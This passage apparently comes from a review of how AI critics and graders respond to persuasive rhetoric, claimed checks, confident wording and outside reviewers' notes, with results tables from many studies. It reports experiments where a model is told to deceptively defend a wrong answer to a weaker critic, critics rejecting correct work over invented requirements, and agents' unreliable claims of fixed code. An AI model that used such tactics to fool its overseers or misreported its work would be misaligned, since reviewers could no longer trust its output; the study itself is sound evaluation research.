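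Warning critics that the explanation might bias them or be persuasive, or asking them to summarize it first, made almost no difference on average. Two critics, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B, account for about three-quarters of the average gain from the conservative instruction. The instruction to answer first was a weak test of solving the problem before judging it, because the critics still had to reply with a single letter and had no space to work anything out.

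### Rhetoric added to faulty mathematics

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how rhetoric affects critics' scores for mathematical solutions. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to college-level problems, and had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate errors of calculation, logic or notation. Critics scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without added rhetoric of seven kinds. None of the 14 critics was a reasoning model.

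The table gives results for three critics, averaged over the six benchmarks, for an appeal to consistency, an appeal to authority, and flattery.

| Critic | Score without rhetoric | Consistency | Authority | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.51 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.38 | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.15 | +0.20 | +0.19 | +0.02 |

Hwang and colleagues report that the appeal to consistency raised the scores GPT-3.5 Turbo gave by 8% on one benchmark, their largest rise for a single benchmark. GPT-4o, which they found the most robust, gave scores up to 4.2% higher. Larger models were not reliably more robust, as the results for the two Qwen models show. Combining several kinds of rhetoric strengthened the effect, and instructions meant to counter the effect removed only part of it.

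More strikingly, the table's first column shows that these critics gave solutions with deliberate errors between 3.4 and 4.2 points out of 5 even without persuasive wording. Some of that may be fair partial credit, since one error need not ruin a solution. Still, persuasive wording added at most 0.2 points to scores that were already high.

Appeals to pity lowered the average score that Qwen2.5-72B gave on all six benchmarks. Across four critics and six benchmarks, pity raised the score in only 7 of 24 cases and claims of majority support in 11. Appeals to consistency raised it in 22 cases, and appeals to reciprocity, which ask for fair treatment in return for effort, raised it in 23. Hwang and colleagues report an average rise for each kind of rhetoric, such as 3.55% for consistency, but they average only over the cases in which the score rose. This makes the rhetoric look more effective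 than it was, especially the weaker kinds.

The experiment used only faulty solutions, so it can't show whether the critics became worse at recognizing errors or more likely to accept any solution. The baseline solutions had nothing added, so it's also unclear how much of the change came from the rhetoric and how much from the extra text. Cai and colleagues used a filler control to address this second problem for images, but this experiment had no equivalent.

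The two studies' results are more consistent than their titles suggest. Every version of a worked solution contains reasoning, so Hwang and colleagues, like Cai and colleagues, measured the effect of adding rhetoric to a text that already gives reasons. One study found a small effect and the other found none. The much larger effect in JUPE came from adding reasons to a bare answer, and Hwang and colleagues tested nothing comparable.

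### Defending a wrong answer under questioning

A critic that can ask questions may be harder to mislead, because follow-up questions can expose a false claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, simulated such exchanges with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended an answer, and the critic, Claude Haiku 4.5, could challenge it for up to 12 rounds before accepting or rejecting it. The critic wrote its objections in a dialogue, not in the long chain of thought that a reasoning-model critic produces.

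In the deceptive test, Sonnet received the correct answer with instructions to choose a plausible wrong one and argue for it. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, or 6.1%. When Sonnet was also told that the critic was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs, or 9.1%. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.307).

Haiku accepted honest mistakes more often than deceptive answers. In ordinary runs with the same two models, Sonnet's first answer was wrong on 47 questions, and Haiku accepted 7 of these answers (14.9%) unchanged. The comparison is not matched, because the deceptive runs covered all 198 questions, including many that Haiku could probably have answered itself, while the honest mistakes were on questions that Sonnet found hard. The 14.9% rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 47 answers.

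On harder questions, critics accepted unintentional errors far more often. Zhang and colleagues report results for 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult problems. Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25.0% of its correct ones, so its acceptance did not indicate that an answer was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better as the critic of GPT-5.5, accepting 73.5% of the correct answers, but it also accepted 36.9% of the wrong ones. None of these answers was meant to mislead the critic, so a wrong argument can evidently be plausible enough to pass without any attempt at deception.

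Another reason Haiku accepts few deceptive answers is that it is reluctant to accept answers in general. In the ordinary GPQA runs, a third of Sonnet's correct first answers were not accepted unchanged, either because Haiku rejected them or because Sonnet changed them under questioning. Haiku's rejection of 91–94% of deliberately false answers is less impressive given that it also rejects many correct ones.

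### Rewording the faulty step

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that rewording a faulty step hardly changed how often critics found it, which suggests that critics don't react strongly to the surface of a text. They tested failure attribution, which means naming the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong, on logs of an agent playing a text-based game. Each log had one inserted error. In one log, the agent declares that a book is ready to be put in place, although according to an earlier step the book was not there.

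Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, paraphrased the agent's reasoning at the faulty step without being told the step was wrong. With the paraphrased reasoning, GPT-4.1's accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose by 1.4 percentage points on 285 logs, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose by 0.4. Both changes are within the range of chance, as are the changes from paraphrasing the step before the error instead. Xu and Gao reviewed 60 of the paraphrases and judged 56 equivalent to the original and 4 slightly different.

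By contrast, removing the agent's reasoning entirely lowered accuracy by 42 to 46 points, from a baseline of 56% to 59%. This test also included o3, a reasoning model that was not in the paraphrase test. The critics thus depended heavily on the content of the reasoning and very little on its wording, which fits the weak effects of rhetoric in the other experiments.

However, the paraphrases kept the step's claims and added no reasons. They weren't attempts to make the step more convincing, so the test doesn't conflict with the effect of explanations in JUPE. They may also have changed the wording only moderately, since a simple classifier that had learned which words occur in faulty steps still picked out the right step in 273 of the 285 rewritten logs. Every log contained an error, so the test couldn't measure false alarms.

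### What a reference solution or marking scheme changes

Olympiad proofs written by strong models are a natural test of plausibility because they give detailed reasons throughout and are often wrong. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 such proofs of 145 competition problems from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Experts graded each proof from 0 to 7. Six models, all reasoning models except GPT-4o, then graded the same proofs.

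Ma and colleagues tested the reference solution and the marking scheme separately, which Ospanov and colleagues did not. In the table, the first number is how many points too high a model's marks were on average, and the number in brackets is the average size of its error, whether too high or too low.

| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 (1.68) | +0.48 (1.33) | −0.38 (1.07) | −0.01 (0.96) |
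| GPT-5 | +1.03 (1.71) | +0.80 (1.40) | −0.18 (1.02) | +0.30 (1.06) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 (2.11) | +1.29 (1.91) | +0.15 (1.14) | +0.63 (1.34) |
| o4-mini | +1.57 (1.91) | +0.95 (1.50) | +0.31 (1.23) | +0.76 (1.37) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 (2.84) | +2.45 (2.74) | +0.42 (1.30) | +0.73 (1.36) |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 (3.00) | +1.89 (2.37) | +1.00 (1.83) | +1.82 (2.20) |

Every grader was too generous when it was given only the problem and the proof. Long reasoning did not prevent this, and DeepSeek-R1 was almost as lenient as GPT-4o. A reference solution helped somewhat, but a marking scheme helped much more. The scheme lists the steps that earn points and the gaps that lose them, so the grader knows what the proof must establish. With a reference solution, the grader has one example of a correct proof and must still work out whether a different argument falls short.

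Adding the reference to the marking scheme made all six graders more generous again, but only o3 became more accurate. The models had written these proofs themselves, so close resemblance to the reference is unlikely to explain the leniency, though it may have in Ospanov and colleagues' test.

The marking scheme made graders stricter and also brought their rankings of the proofs closer to the experts'. Ma and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Being equally generous to every proof doesn't change a grader's tau. With neither document, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.10, so its marks barely reflected the quality of the proofs. With the marking scheme alone, it scored 0.45, and GPT-5 rose from 0.40 to 0.54. In signal detection terms, this looks like better sensitivity as well as a stricter criterion.

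Some of the improvement may come from giving a model the same marking scheme that the experts consulted, since its marks were compared with theirs. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions, although the experts could give credit for other valid approaches. The experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality, so a weak scheme among the rest could have led both experts and models to make the same mistakes.

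Leniency matters most when a critic chooses among many attempts, because it may pick a convincing but flawed proof over a sound one. Ma and colleagues had critics pick the best of 16 proofs. A simple critic that only judged proofs correct or incorrect chose proofs that averaged 2.48 points out of 7. Their system, ProofGrader, combines a strong reasoning model with both documents and several independent gradings, and its choices averaged 4.14. Choosing by the experts' marks would have averaged 4.62.

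## Stated confidence and claims of having checked

The explanations that made critics more accepting in JUPE contained reasons, which a critic could have compared with the image. A solution can also contain assertions about the work itself, such as "clearly" or "I verified this", that give a critic nothing to examine. Take the faulty solution to √(x + 7) = x + 1 that skips the check for extra roots, and add a sentence to its last step:

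- Step 2. The solutions are x = 2 and x = −3. I verified both in the original equation.

The added sentence doesn't change the mathematics. It is only a claim that someone did a calculation, whereas a reason would include the calculation for the critic to examine. The matched correct solution would read "The only solution is x = 2. I verified this in the original equation."

The sentence could make a critic more trusting. The faulty solution's most visible flaw is that it contains no check, and a critic that would have objected to this may now assume one took place. It would then miss more errors and raise fewer false alarms, so the criterion c would rise. The sentence could instead give the critic one more claim to confirm. A critic that objects to whatever it cannot confirm would then flag more solutions, both correct and faulty, and c would fall.

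Stated confidence and claims of having checked deserve little weight either way. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models word their answers to questions, found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge is some evidence of error. But hedging scored only 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claims of finished work can be unreliable too. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten claims by AI agents that they had fixed some code, and four failed, though ten claims are far too few to estimate a general rate.

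### Claimed checks and false alarms

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built SPC, tested both predictions in *Beyond Accuracy*. Their critics reviewed restaurant recommendations rather than mathematics. Each of the 19 tasks includes a request with several requirements, a list of restaurants, excerpts from real customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which either meets every requirement or breaks exactly one. In one task, a user wants an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. Le Sel meets every requirement. Chateau West's listed price tier is too high, and one reviewer complains about an $80 meal for two.

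The recommendation comes with one of four accounts of how the assistant reached it:

- None: only the recommendation.
- Concise: a four-step summary.
- Detailed: seven steps, which go through the requirements and declare each one satisfied.
- False verification: the detailed account plus a claim to have re-examined one requirement and confirmed it. In the faulty version, this is the requirement that the restaurant fails.

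The critics were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next-80B. Their instructions warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong and told them to check its claims against the evidence. Each critic judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgments. Chen and colleagues do not say whether any of the critics reasoned at length before giving a verdict, and Gemma 3 is not a reasoning model, so it is unclear how far these results apply to reasoning-model critics.

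Half of the judgments used review excerpts labeled with the restaurant's name, and the other half used the same excerpts without names. The table shows results for the unnamed excerpts, averaged over the five critics.

| Account | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
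| False verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

In the combined results with and without names, the critics detected between 99.3% and 100% of errors for each of the four accounts, and in 98% of detections they named the requirement that the restaurant failed. Claimed checks led these critics to reject more correct recommendations, but not to overlook errors. In 1,000 unlabeled cases, half of them flawed, a detailed account would prevent about 7 missed errors and cause about 105 extra false alarms.

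On average, each step up the list of accounts multiplied the odds of a false alarm by 1.44, enough to take a critic from a 39% false-alarm rate to about 48%. The concise and detailed accounts each added about ten percentage points, but the extra claim of a second check added nothing. Chen and colleagues infer that length alone can't explain the rise, since the longest account was no worse than the detailed one. However, the detailed account was longer than the concise one and also made more claims. The experiment had no equally long account without those claims, so it doesn't separate the effect of claimed checks from that of extra text.

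Critics also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. The next table compares results with no account and with the false-verification account for the three critics that changed most.

| Critic | False alarms without restaurant names | False alarms with restaurant names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

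The two Claude models' false-alarm rates changed little. Without names, they rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and neither model showed a clear trend across the four accounts. Both models come from the same developer, so it is hard to say why they were less affected.

Adding the restaurants' names cut the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds. To find out why, Chen and colleagues had two language models classify the reasons that critics gave for all 934 false alarms, and two people checked a sample. Without names, about 60% of the reasons were that the critic could not tell which restaurant a review described. With names, this reason disappeared. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the critic counted a requirement as failed because no review confirmed it. In most of the others, the critic cited evidence that did not actually count against the restaurant.

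Names lowered false alarms for every account, but the rates still rose as the accounts became more detailed, so part of the effect doesn't depend on confusing evidence. The critics' confidence did not reliably indicate false alarms. Qwen3-Next's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was more informative, at 15.7 points lower for false alarms.

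### Did the critics become worse, or only stricter?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts shifted the criterion and left sensitivity intact. The rise in false alarms is clear, but the conclusion about sensitivity is less certain because detection was close to 100%. Each row of the first table is based on about 285 judgments of flawed recommendations. The critics missed about four with no account and none with a detailed one. If they had also missed four with a detailed account, d′ would have fallen from 2.4 to about 1.9.

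Individual critics also differ. The published false-alarm rates and values of c for the unlabeled reviews imply that Gemma's d′ rose from about 1.9 to 2.2, which is consistent with a shift in criterion alone. Qwen3-Next's d′ fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. It caught every flawed recommendation with or without an account, so its detection rate could not rise along with its false alarms. Only a test with harder errors could show whether it had become worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones or just more likely to object.

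Harder errors would also test the trust prediction more fully. The evidence against each faulty recommendation was always visible, and Chen and colleagues note that a claim of having checked might still hide an error that takes more work to find. The altered step 2 is closer to such an error, because a critic has to substitute x = −3 itself.

### Why the criterion moved the other way in JUPE

Explanations in JUPE raised acceptance of both wrong and correct answers, so c rose, whereas c fell in *Beyond Accuracy*. The published values of c for JUPE have the opposite sign, which can make the two results look alike. The experiments differ in several ways at once.

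| | JUPE | *Beyond Accuracy* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge one answer about an image | Judge whether a choice meets several requirements |
| Added text | Reasons for the answer | Claims that checks took place |
| Evidence | In an image the critic must interpret | In written reviews and listed attributes |
| Critics | 14 models, with little or no reasoning | Five models, reasoning not specified |
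| Detection without added text | 42% | 99% |
| False alarms without added text | 23% | 39% without restaurant names |
| Change in c | +0.39 to +0.45 | about −0.6 without restaurant names |

The choice of critics can't fully account for the difference, because Gemma 3 27B was a critic in both experiments. Cai and colleagues report that in JUPE it rejected 33% of the correct answers without an explanation and 18% with a plain explanation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, its false-alarm rate rose from 37% to 58%. The starting rates were similar, so a high initial false-alarm rate doesn't by itself determine whether a critic's rate will rise or fall.

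The kind of text is a more promising explanation. In Cai and colleagues' controls, text without relevant reasons did not make critics more accepting. Like the generic filler in those controls, claims of checking offer no specific support. But the filler lowered c by only 0.08, which is too little to explain the size of the effect in *Beyond Accuracy*. Neither experiment compared reasons with claimed checks on the same task.

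Two tests have only partly examined how the visibility of evidence affects critics. In one, naming the restaurants made the evidence easier to use and reduced false alarms, but did not reverse the trend. In the other, Cai and colleagues degraded some of the images, and explanations still made critics more accepting. Neither test compared a condition that hid the decisive evidence with one that showed it.

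The task may also matter, because a critic that must confirm several requirements has more ways to find a recommendation unproven than one that judges a single answer. But nobody has tested this by varying the number of requirements while keeping the added text the same. The instructions in *Beyond Accuracy* also encouraged suspicion. In JUPE, though, telling critics to be conservative undid only part of the shift towards acceptance, which suggests that instructions alone would not reverse the shift.

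An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same critics correct and flawed solutions that include a reason, a claimed check, both or neither, with filler to keep the lengths equal. The flawed solutions should include both obvious errors and errors that require a calculation the solution doesn't show. For √(x + 7) = x + 1, the reason could be "x + 7 is positive at both roots" and the claimed check could be "I verified both roots".

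A critic can accept a misleading assertion even when it can see evidence against it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether four critics could tell if cited documents were still in force, given a publisher's record of replacements. With a correct record, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the record lacked some replacements, they missed many outdated citations that they could find from the texts alone. This happened even when the record's only statement was that it contained no replacement, which was true. Labeling the record unverified or incomplete restored most of the lost detections for three of the critics, but also the false alarms they had made when they relied on the texts. A critic that doubts a worker's account of its own checks may still defer to a record that looks official.

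### Verdicts from an outside reviewer

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which critics also deferred to reviewers. The critics judged whether AI agents had completed tasks such as repairing software, organizing files or updating a database, and could run code and inspect the results before deciding. One of the four critics, gpt-oss-120b, is a reasoning model, and the other three can run with or without a thinking phase.

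Brown and colleagues had each critic judge each item three times and took the majority verdict. They then added a note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict, and took the majority of three more judgments. The table shows how often the note overturned a correct verdict across all five sets of tasks. The overall rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Critic | All correct verdicts overturned | Correct work newly rejected | Flawed work newly accepted |
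|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 43% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28% | 36% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 23% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 10% | 12% |

The note could therefore increase false alarms or reduce detection, depending on its verdict. SWE-Bench-Verified, a large set of software repairs, dominates these totals. Without it, every critic was easier to push towards rejecting correct work than towards accepting flawed work. Opus 4.7, for example, rejected correct work in 55% of cases and accepted flawed work in 24%.

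Some verdicts would change from run to run even without a note. But the expert's note overturned 31% of correct verdicts, averaged across critics and task sets, while a weak remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned 11%. Run-to-run variation therefore can't explain most of the effect of the expert's note.

The critics often had the right evidence. In one task, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The critic confirmed that all 200 were there and met the requirements, then rejected the work and deferred to the expert. A panel of three language models judged that in 67% of Sonnet's overturned verdicts and 75% of Opus's, the critic had investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. Both Claude models were also more likely to change a correct verdict in runs where they investigated for longer, while the other two models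 were less likely to. Harder cases may lead to both longer investigations and more deference, so this doesn't show that investigating causes the mistakes.

Brown and colleagues also varied the wording of the note. In this test, Sonnet 4.6 had to say which of seven or nine kinds of fault appeared in an agent's failed attempt, and the note asserted that they all did. The effect is the share of previously unmarked faults that Sonnet marked after reading the note.

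| Wording or source of the note | Effect |
|---|---|
| An automated checker says the faults are "definitely" there | 62% |
| An automated checker says they are "likely" there | 41% |
| An automated checker says they are "possibly" there | 22% |
| A domain expert says they are there | 80% |
| No source says who identified them | 62% |
| An earlier language-model critic says they are there | 38% |

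Notes had a larger effect when they were worded more confidently, and when they came from a human expert rather than another model. Notes that asked Sonnet to check for the faults without saying they were present had an effect of only 22–24%. These percentages measure change from Sonnet's original answers, not mistakes, because there was no independent list of the faults in each attempt.

A note about a verdict also differs from confident wording inside a solution. The note gives the critic someone else's conclusion, so adding "definitely" strengthens a direct instruction about which answer to expect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, every account endorsed the recommendation, yet the critics became more likely to reject it. The source may explain the difference, because the accounts came from the assistant under review and the note came from an apparently independent expert. Neither group tested the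 same claim from both sources.

In a test of Sonnet 4.6, a warning against deferring to earlier verdicts reduced the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Across all four critics, about a third of the corrections had come from a useful new check that the note prompted.

### "Clearly" and "by definition"

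*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test in stepwise mathematics. The researchers put phrases such as "Clearly," "Obviously," or "By definition," before every step of 4,687 solutions to school and competition problems. About half the solutions contained inserted errors that led to a wrong answer. Five process reward models and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model prompted to act as a critic, scored the solutions. None was a reasoning-model critic.

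The phrases had little effect. Shihab and colleagues measured the correlation between each model's scores and the correctness of the solutions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. For the five process reward models, the correlation started between 0.10 and 0.43 and fell by at most 0.02. For Llama-3, it fell by 0.006 from 0.340. The phrases raised the score by more than 10% on 13.9% of solutions for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the most affected model, and on 2.8% to 9.5% for the other four process reward models. PRMBench suggests something similar for reasoning models, which detected confidently worded errors more easily than most other kinds.

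Some of these phrases add a claim to the step. "By definition", unlike "clearly", gives a reason, and often a false one. For example, x = 2 solves √(x + 7) = x + 1, but not by definition, so a strict critic could reasonably object to a sentence saying that it does. Human reviewers nevertheless judged that the added phrases left the reasoning valid in 98.9% of the solutions they examined.

Shihab and colleagues found much larger effects when they inserted whole steps that restated earlier work. Some of these began with a claim of checking, such as "Before continuing, I'll verify the current state". With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the inserted steps raised the score by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions. The way the scores are combined helps to explain this. Each model's score for a solution is the average over its steps. If k original steps have an average score r, and m inserted steps have an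 average score s, the overall score changes by

m(s − r) / (k + m).

If five steps average 0.60, adding two restatements that score 0.90 each raises the average to about 0.69, even though any wrong step is still there. A rule that flags the first step scoring below 0.5 would avoid this problem, provided the inserted text didn't also change the wrong step's score. The experiment mixed claims of checking with plain restatements, so it can't show whether the claims had a separate effect. The reported score increases also combine correct and flawed solutions, so the effect on detection and false alarms is unclear.

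Confident wording did appear to make people less likely to report errors. In the study of moral judgments described earlier, Park and colleagues gave each justification a hedged, neutral or confident tone. The hedged versions used words such as "might" and "seems", and the confident ones used "definitely" and "without doubt". The 800 human readers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged justifications, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone had no clear effect on how much they agreed with the judgment or trusted the system.

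Park and colleagues interpret this as a loss of error detection, especially for omissions. But the overall percentages appear to include intact justifications, since readers flagged the three kinds of flawed justification about 58% of the time on average, well above all three figures for tone. Some of the drop could therefore be a fall in false alarms, which would mean readers became more accepting but not necessarily worse at finding errors. The result also comes only from human readers. The tests of six models on the same material compare kinds of error rather than tones, so they don't show whether a language-model critic would react to confident wording in the same way.

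## False alarms on correct and unusual steps

Claims of having checked can make a critic reject correct work. An unfamiliar method might do the same. Take this solution to √(x + 7) = x + 1:

- Step 0. x = 2 is a solution, because √9 = 3 and 2 + 1 = 3.
- Step 1. A square root is never negative, so every solution has x + 1 ≥ 0, which means x ≥ −1.
- Step 2. For x ≥ −1, the function √(x + 7) − x − 1 strictly decreases, because its derivative, 1/(2√(x + 7)) − 1, is negative there. It therefore equals zero at most once.
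- Step 3. The only solution is x = 2.

Every step is right. When x is at least −1, √(x + 7) is at least √6, or about 2.45, so the derivative is at most about −0.8. A function that keeps falling can't reach zero twice, so 2 is the only solution.

Most textbook solutions square both sides. A critic that expects the algebra to produce the answer may call step 0 a guess, since the solution doesn't explain where the 2 came from. The solver may have guessed it, but the proof is still valid because steps 1 and 2 rule out every other value. The objection would be justified if the solution jumped from step 0 to step 3, since it would then have shown only that 2 works. A critic therefore has to read steps 1 and 2 before it can judge the method fairly.

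An unusual correct step, then, is a valid step that competent readers would rarely expect at that point. It is easy to confuse with three other things:

- A terse step leaves out work. "Squaring gives x = 2 or x = −3, and only 2 works" is brief but entirely conventional.
- A step can depart from the reference solution without being unusual. If the reference used the decreasing function, ordinary squaring would depart from it.
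- A step can break an unstated convention. An instructor who has not taught derivatives may want an algebraic solution, even if the problem doesn't ask for one.

A step can be several of these at once. If a critic rejects step 2 above, the verdict alone doesn't show whether the cause was the method, the missing algebra or the difference from a reference.

### Correct hardware that critics rejected

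Critics can raise many false alarms even on work that wasn't chosen for being unusual. In Mahmud's hardware test, twelve critics each judged 114 correct modules and 114 buggy ones. Together they rejected a correct module 325 times and accepted a buggy one 59 times. Their false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. The table shows the five critics that reasoned before answering, followed by three that did not. The last two columns are calculated from the counts.

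| Critic | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, thinking | 1.8% | 2.6% | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% | 4.0 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0% | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 1.8% | 3.1 | −0.5 |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 2.6% | 2.9 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 1.9 | −1.2 |
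| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 0.9 | −0.2 |

(Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs, so its d′ and c use the correction for extreme rates.)

The five reasoning critics rejected 10% of correct modules, and the other seven rejected 33%. The reasoning critics also missed fewer bugs, so they were better at telling correct modules from buggy ones, not just less likely to reject modules. But the comparison mixes different models. With thinking switched off, Claude Haiku 5.5 also rejected only 2 of the 114 correct modules, though its answers were nearly as long as with thinking on.

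Mahmud found three recurring reasons for rejecting correct code. Some critics misapplied the rules of Verilog. For example, one correct module shifts a 4-bit number left and stores the result in an 8-bit wire. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 98% confident that the shift would cut the result to 4 bits, but Verilog widens the number to match its destination. Other critics invented requirements about timing, reset style or coding conventions that the specification didn't contain. Others rejected constructs that are legal in SystemVerilog, the newer version of the language.

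The last of these comes closest to penalizing an unusual step, while the invented requirements resemble an unstated convention that only the critic holds. Mahmud classified the false alarms of five critics. The three that reasoned first raised 23 false alarms. Ten concerned matters such as bit widths and encodings, seven timing or reset behavior, and six legal constructs and similar points of style. Complexity matters as well as convention, since long designs with several blocks drew the most rejections.

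The mistaken complaints that cause false alarms can also count as detections when a module is buggy. In one module, the specification required all stored values to change only on a clock edge, but the code also allowed a reset at any moment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected the module because they objected to a legal way of driving an output, and neither mentioned the reset. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted that construct but overlooked the reset, the only bug it missed.

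Such lucky detections were uncommon. Mahmud audited the explanations for 1,309 correct detections, and a human check confirmed that 48 rested on a defect that didn't exist. Nine of those 48 came from GPT-4.1, which had 112 detections in total. GPT-4.1 therefore usually found the real bug when there was one, but it also rejected 59% of the modules that had none, which suggests that it was poor at concluding that a module had no bugs. The audit covered only buggy modules, so the three reasons for false alarms come from Mahmud's own reading of the rejections, without the same cross-checking.

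### Do language models object more than process reward models?

Process reward models usually don't explain their objections, so they might make different mistakes from critics that write out their reasons. *LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. Fifteen language models wrote the solutions, and three people labeled the first wrong step, if any, in each. The paper concludes that language-model critics tend to report too many errors, while process reward models tend to overlook them.

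That conclusion is based only on flawed solutions. A critic was counted as reporting "too many" errors if it flagged a correct step before the first wrong one, and as overlooking an error if it accepted the first wrong step. The table gives both rates for the four best critics of each kind. The last column gives the false-alarm rate on correct solutions, averaged over the benchmark's nine subjects.

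| Critic | Flawed: flagged too early | Flawed: passed over the error | Correct: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.3% | 24.4% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 28.0% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.7% | 18.1% | 30.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 22.4% | 35.8% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 16.6% | 56.7% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL | 20.4% | 58.5% | 32.9% |
| VersaPRM | 19.6% | 54.4% | 50.2% |
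| Universal-PRM-7B | 34.4% | 41.2% | 51.0% |

The first four critics are language models and the last four are process reward models. On flawed solutions, the language models flagged a step before the error more often, in 29% of cases on average against 23%, but missed the error about half as often. The process reward models, which have a reputation for overlooking errors, also raised more false alarms on correct solutions, 38% on average against 27%.

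Some of these false alarms may come from how Sun and colleagues set the cut-offs. VersaPRM and Universal-PRM-7B, which had the most false alarms, give numerical scores, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that produced the best F1 on 40 solutions per subject. A different cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms but more missed errors.

Sun and colleagues also say that both kinds of critic under-report errors overall, because both were more accurate on correct solutions than on flawed ones. This is hard to accept for GPT-5.5, which named the right step in about 40% of flawed solutions but failed on most of the others by objecting too early. A critic can fail on flawed solutions because it is too ready to object, as with the process reward model whose threshold Zheng and colleagues refitted.

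The process reward models did particularly poorly on inductive reasoning, where a solver infers a general rule from examples. They flagged 51.5% to 89% of the correct solutions in this subject, while the four language models flagged 17% to 28%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained on mathematics, flagged 69.5% of the correct solutions in inductive reasoning but no more than 17% in any other subject. Proposing a rule from examples is a little like naming x = 2, because the step doesn't follow from the lines before it and only later checks can support it. The process reward models may have treated such steps as guesses, or the kind of problem may have been unfamiliar to them.

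The language models in the table ran with thinking off. With thinking on, GPT-5.5's average F1 rose from 50.1 to 58.9, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose only from 63.8 to 64.4. It is unclear from F1 whether the gains came from fewer false alarms. On mathematical solutions, Mazaheri and Mazaheri measured false-alarm rates of about 6% for two Qwen models with thinking on, so the high rates in science and logic may not apply to mathematics.

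### Grading an unexpected approach

Student proofs are more direct evidence because students often take routes the instructor did not. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, had o3-mini, a small reasoning model, grade 30 students' answers to a difficult proof question from a university course on economics and computing. For each of the question's five parts, two copies of the model each chose an item from the marking scheme, and a third picked the better choice. The model also received the instructor's solution. One graduate and one undergraduate teaching assistant graded each answer separately.

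The two assistants chose the same item for the quality of the solution 87% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed 93% of the time, but the model agreed with either group only 33% of the time.

Mahinpei and colleagues read the disagreements to find out why. The model often found a real mistake but deducted more for it than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. Sometimes it gave a lower mark because the student's approach was very different from the instructor's solution.

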